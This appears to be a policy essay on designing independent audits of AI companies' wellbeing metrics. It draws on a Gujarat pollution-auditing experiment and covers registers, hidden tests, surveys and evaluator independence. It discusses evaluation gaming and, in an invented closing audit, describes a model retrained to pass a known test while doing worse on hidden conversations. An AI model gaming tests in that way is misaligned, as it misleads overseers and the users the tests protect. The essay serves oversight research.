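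Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Plants hired private firms, which visited three times a year to measure emissions. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even with these rules, many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest one cost roughly 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample.

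Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
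- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest auditors. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less.

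The changes were all introduced together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, though weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. An AI company that knows when an auditor will test its model has a similar opportunity.

### What carries over to conversation data

Repeat measurement should work even better for an assistant than for a factory, because a second auditor can grade exactly the same conversations, while a factory's emissions change before the second engineer arrives. But whether a reply is desirable is less objective than a pollutant's concentration, and OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about it. A bonus for matching the second auditor's grades might therefore mostly reward auditors for guessing what other graders think.

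An accuracy bonus makes more sense where the auditor knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An auditor of an AI company could open 400 accounts, simulate users who grow attached to the assistant, and see how many appear in the company's count. If 300 did, the detector would be catching about 75% of simulated cases, give or take four percentage points. Real users may be harder to detect than simulated ones, but outsiders currently have no estimate for OpenAI's detector.

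Random assignment is harder to copy in AI, partly because few organisations can evaluate a leading model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such organisations, has twelve members. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of them share staff and funders with the AI industry and its associated charities. Choosing an evaluator at random won't remove such ties if nearly every candidate has them.

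A central fund is more practical. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pool their money in a fund started by their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Gujarat's experience supports the second approach, because the plants there had no say in which auditor got the money. The fund must also pay enough for thorough audits. A hypothetical budget of $20 million a year for auditing OpenAI would be less than 0.1% of the company's projected 2026 revenue, though a start-up's bill would have to be much smaller.

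Duflo and colleagues think plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator, which could disconnect their electricity, to receive reliable reports. The biggest difference for AI companies is that no regulator has a comparable penalty for a falling reliance score. Better audits could therefore give the public accurate bad news about an assistant without leading the company to change it.

### Fixing definitions and limits in advance

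A public register of changes to wellbeing metrics would make redefinition easier to spot. For each metric, the company would record the exact definition, the version of the test and grader, and the date and reason for every change. It would also run both the old and new versions for a few releases. Such a register could have shown readers why OpenAI published two different reliance scores for the same August 2025 model within about two weeks.

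A register does not improve a bad metric. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric would have rewarded angry comments even if the company had published the formula. Publishing too much detail would also help engineers train a model to pass the test, so an AI company should describe its test publicly but keep the test conversations private.

Setting a limit for the wellbeing score before the test makes a poor score harder to explain away or to outweigh with growth. The company would give the auditor the limit, the size of the test and the name of the person who can grant an exception. It might sometimes need an exception, for example to release an urgent security fix, but it should publish the reason.

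A company can still game a limit by setting it leniently or by hiding a bad result inside an average. Ruan and colleagues propose safeguards that prevent gains in one part of a person's life from concealing losses in another. For an assistant, this would mean a separate limit on reliance, so that better homework help could not offset greater dependence.

In Gujarat, false readings often clustered just below the legal limit. An auditor could similarly check whether many AI releases barely pass. Such a cluster would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove cheating, because an honest company that repairs each model until it passes would produce the same pattern.

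### Access to experiments and older versions

An auditor who sees A/B results can find out whether growth outweighed wellbeing in a launch decision. The results should include versions the company abandoned, which system cards leave out. They might show that the company rejected an engaging version because people became too attached, or that it passed over a safer one.

Staff could leave an embarrassing experiment off the list, so the auditor should take the list directly from the testing software. Companies will object that their experiments reveal future products, but an auditor doesn't need the code, only the results for a few agreed metrics and enough description to understand what changed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests further precautions, such as company-managed devices, activity logs and restrictions on taking copies away, and warns that a developer with too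 much control over an assessor's notes can undermine the assessment.

Some companies have begun to allow this kind of access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. A similar review could cover emotional reliance, which the announcement doesn't list among its examples.

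To detect slow drift, the auditor also needs the company to keep a small, random group of users on an older version for six months or a year. This makes it harder to blame exam season for a gradual rise in dependence, because users of both versions go through the same exams.

Keeping an old model running costs money, and its users miss any improvements. The company also can't ethically withhold a fix for how the model handles suicidal users, but if it applies the fix to both the old and new models, comparing them won't show the fix's effect. Groups kept on an old model should therefore be small and temporary, and the company should record every fix it applies to both models.

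### Surveys by an independent panel

Companies can't tell from their logs whether people see their friends less, so someone has to ask users. Since 2023, the Neely Center at the University of Southern California has surveyed a panel of American adults for its index of user experience on social media. It asks about negative experiences on each platform, and about whether people learned something useful or felt connected to others. Because the center runs the survey, companies can't redefine the questions or withhold the answers.

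But a general panel contains too few people with rare problems to track those problems. If 3,000 members of a 10,000-person panel used ChatGPT every week, and 0.15% of them were emotionally attached to it, the panel would include four or five attached users. The panel could still track milder problems that affect many people. One assistant may also attract lonelier people than another, so a difference between their users doesn't show that either assistant caused it.

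The company can reduce both problems by sending the auditor's survey to random users in its A/B test and to additional users its detector has flagged. It can withhold users' names from the auditor unless they consent. People who answer may still differ from those who don't, as in the earlier OpenAI and MIT survey.

The timing of measurement also matters. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer an optional mode trained and judged on long-term wellbeing, in which users could also choose whether the assistant carries out a request, thinks it through with them or challenges them. The companies would measure outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals days, weeks or longer after a conversation. These later surveys would catch regret that an immediate rating would miss. For example, someone who asked for help with an angry letter to a sister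 might rate the letter highly that evening and, three weeks later, regret sending it.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that delayed outcomes are hard to train on. The sister's reaction may have little to do with the letter, and even if it does, the company has to work out which of forty replies was responsible. An optional mode would also miss people who prefer flattery and never turn it on. But a measure doesn't have to be good enough for training to be useful in an audit. It may even work better if the company never trains on it, because the company then has fewer chances to improve the answers without improving people's lives.

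### Hidden tests and second auditors

A company that knows the test questions can train its model on the answers. The usual defence is to hide the questions, which makes it harder to raise a reliance score without changing how the assistant behaves with users. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme that will evaluate models on blind datasets.

Once an auditor sends the hidden conversations to a company's servers, though, the company may be able to keep them. The auditor should therefore retire each set after use or run the test in a sealed system. Hiding the conversations also doesn't help if the company submits one model and releases another. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that auditors test a version before release and publish the results at launch, but concedes that verifying that the two versions match isn't easy. The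 auditor could repeat some of the test from ordinary accounts after launch.

If an audit's hidden test covers a wide range of conversations, a model that learns through training to do well on it has probably improved. If the test is narrow, a model could learn to pass by adding "You might also call a friend" to every reply, while users learned to ignore the sentence.

A second auditor can catch mistakes or leniency by the first and settle a company's complaint that a test is faulty. Repeating a random fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, may be enough to keep the first auditor careful. The two should use different methods where possible. If both use the same language model to grade replies, they may agree because they make the same mistakes.

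### Publication, privacy and future access

These audit designs don't help the public if the company can suppress the report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they fear the findings could reveal trade secrets. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow only temporary redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

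The letter's position seems about right for wellbeing. A company may have good reason to keep an unreleased feature or an exact return rate secret for a while, but it has much less reason to hide that its reliance score fell or that a release missed its own limit.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because people tell assistants things they would not show an auditor. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that for Transluce's crisis tests, the companies scanned a week of chats and sent anonymised patterns instead of conversations. This protects users, but the auditor has to trust the company's scan. A possible compromise is for the auditor to write the scanning program and the company to run it and share only the totals. The planted accounts described above would help the auditor check that the company ran the program properly.

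An auditor with a guaranteed right to publish may still hold back criticism. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report could never be invited back. This is another reason for a central body to assign auditors, because a company could not then replace a critic with someone friendlier. The letter also asks for funding that continues after unflattering findings.

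### AEF-1 and Transluce's contract template

AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* dates to December 2025, is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the forum. An evaluator fills in a checklist about its independence, access and transparency. Among other things, the company under test must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest and publish its policies on handling them and on reporting flaws.

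Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees. These donations were unrestricted, Transluce gives no funder editorial control, and neither company paid it directly. Still, more than a third of its revenue came from people whose employers it evaluates, and readers can take that into account only because Transluce published the figures.

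Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce warns developers before publishing a security vulnerability that criminals could exploit, but it puts flaws that affect users' wellbeing in a separate category. This distinction is sensible because publishing that a chatbot flatters lonely people gives an attacker little help.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in AEF-1. The standard asks only whether evaluation staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month or is discussing a job there. The scientific journal PNAS asks about the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also doesn't explicitly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though it requires disclosure of a competitor's shares.

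One of Bak-Coleman's examples is a coauthor of Transluce's mental health report who had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o, one of the models in the report. There is no sign that this softened the findings, which were harsh on GPT-4o. Still, a question about work in the past few years would easily close the gap. It would not change who pays evaluators or who decides whether they get access again, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that those incentives matter.

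Transluce also published a template of its agreements with the three companies that gave it special access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such agreements cover access, the handling of confidential information, the evaluator's independence, and protection from legal action. A public template lets readers check these terms, and a smaller evaluator can cite it when a company demands a veto. But a company could still refuse to sign, or insist on worse terms from an evaluator with less bargaining power.

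### A duty of loyalty and separate teams

Audits would be simpler if the law obliged AI companies to put users' interests first. Lange argues that developers of assistants people use over a long period owe those users the four duties of a fiduciary, such as a trustee: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Lange reasons that companies design these assistants to appear attentive and invite continuing reliance, which amounts to a promise to act for the user.

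A company could break this duty without causing any proven harm, so auditors wouldn't need to establish that a rare harm had increased, which they often can't do. They could instead check whether growth figures had influenced how the company trained its assistant.

A company could neutralise the conflict by separating the teams. The people who set the assistant's training goals and judge its reliance scores would not see return rates, and their managers' bonuses would not depend on growth. An auditor could check this fairly easily from reporting lines and data permissions. However, the chief executive would still run both teams and could overrule the wellbeing team, as Zuckerberg did with the ban on cosmetic surgery filters. Separation might also leave that team with even less influence over the product.

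Lange's proposal is a philosophical argument, and its legal basis is open to dispute. Lange notes that some scholars see fiduciary duties as default terms of a contract. If they are right, a company might try to remove the duty in its terms of service. But Lange says the law typically holds fiduciaries to such duties even when a contract disclaims them.

### An invented audit

This example is invented, though its reliance scores resemble the unconfirmed ones for OpenAI's October 2026 update. An AI company with 100 million users releases an update that raises the share who return each day from 60% to 61%. The model's reliance score falls from 0.92 to 0.77 on a test of 1,000 replies from each version. The company says the test is faulty because the grader mistakes ordinary friendliness for encouraging dependence.

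The auditor starts with the register, which records that the company changed its grader a month earlier. Running the old version through the new grader lowers its score to 0.88. So the change of grader explains 4 of the 15 points and leaves the other 11 unexplained.

A second auditor then has clinicians grade all 2,000 replies without knowing which version wrote them. They find that the new grader wrongly failed 40 of the old version's replies and wrongly passed 10, so the old version had 90 real failures. The grader wrongly failed 70 of the new version's replies and wrongly passed 20, so the new version had 180.

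| | Old version | New version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the company published | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| New grader for both versions | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Clinicians' grades | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

The company was right that the grader was too strict. But the rate of bad replies still doubled, from 9% to 18%, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large in a test of this size.

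Before the test, the company had promised not to release a version that scored more than 0.03 below the old one. The corrected drop is three times that limit, so the release broke that promise. Without a limit set in advance, the auditor could have said only that the score had worsened, and the company could have replied that 0.82 was good enough.

The A/B records suggest why the company may have released it anyway. The company had tested another version that scored 0.90 with the clinicians and raised daily return by 0.4 points instead of 1. By choosing the more engaging version, it gained 600,000 more returning users a day. The records don't show the managers' reasons, and the abandoned version may have had another fault, but the company now has a specific choice to explain.

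To find out whether the update affected real users, the auditor compares a million people who received it with a million whom the company had randomly kept on the previous version. After three months, the company's detector flags 2,300 people in the first group and 2,000 in the second. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the second group had stayed on a version from a year earlier, the comparison would have measured the combined effect of a year of updates rather than the effect of this one.

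An independent survey of 2,000 people from each group is less conclusive. Four weeks after the update, average loneliness is 0.03 standard deviations higher among users of the new version, but the margin of error is 0.06, so the auditor can't tell whether users in general became lonelier. The survey also can't rule out serious harm to the attached users, because each sample probably contains only four or five of them.

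The company now retrains the model and announces a score of 0.93 on its usual test. On 500 hidden conversations, the retrained model scores 0.83, while the old version scores 0.90. Retraining apparently taught the model to pass the usual test without making it as safe as the old version.

The contract gives the company 30 days to ask the auditor to remove trade secrets, but no veto. The company asks the auditor to leave out the exact return rates and the description of the abandoned version, and the auditor agrees to withhold both for six months. The auditor immediately publishes the reliance scores, the broken limit and the failed repair. The company can still say that its test was faulty, but readers will know that the fault accounts for only 6 of the 15 points.
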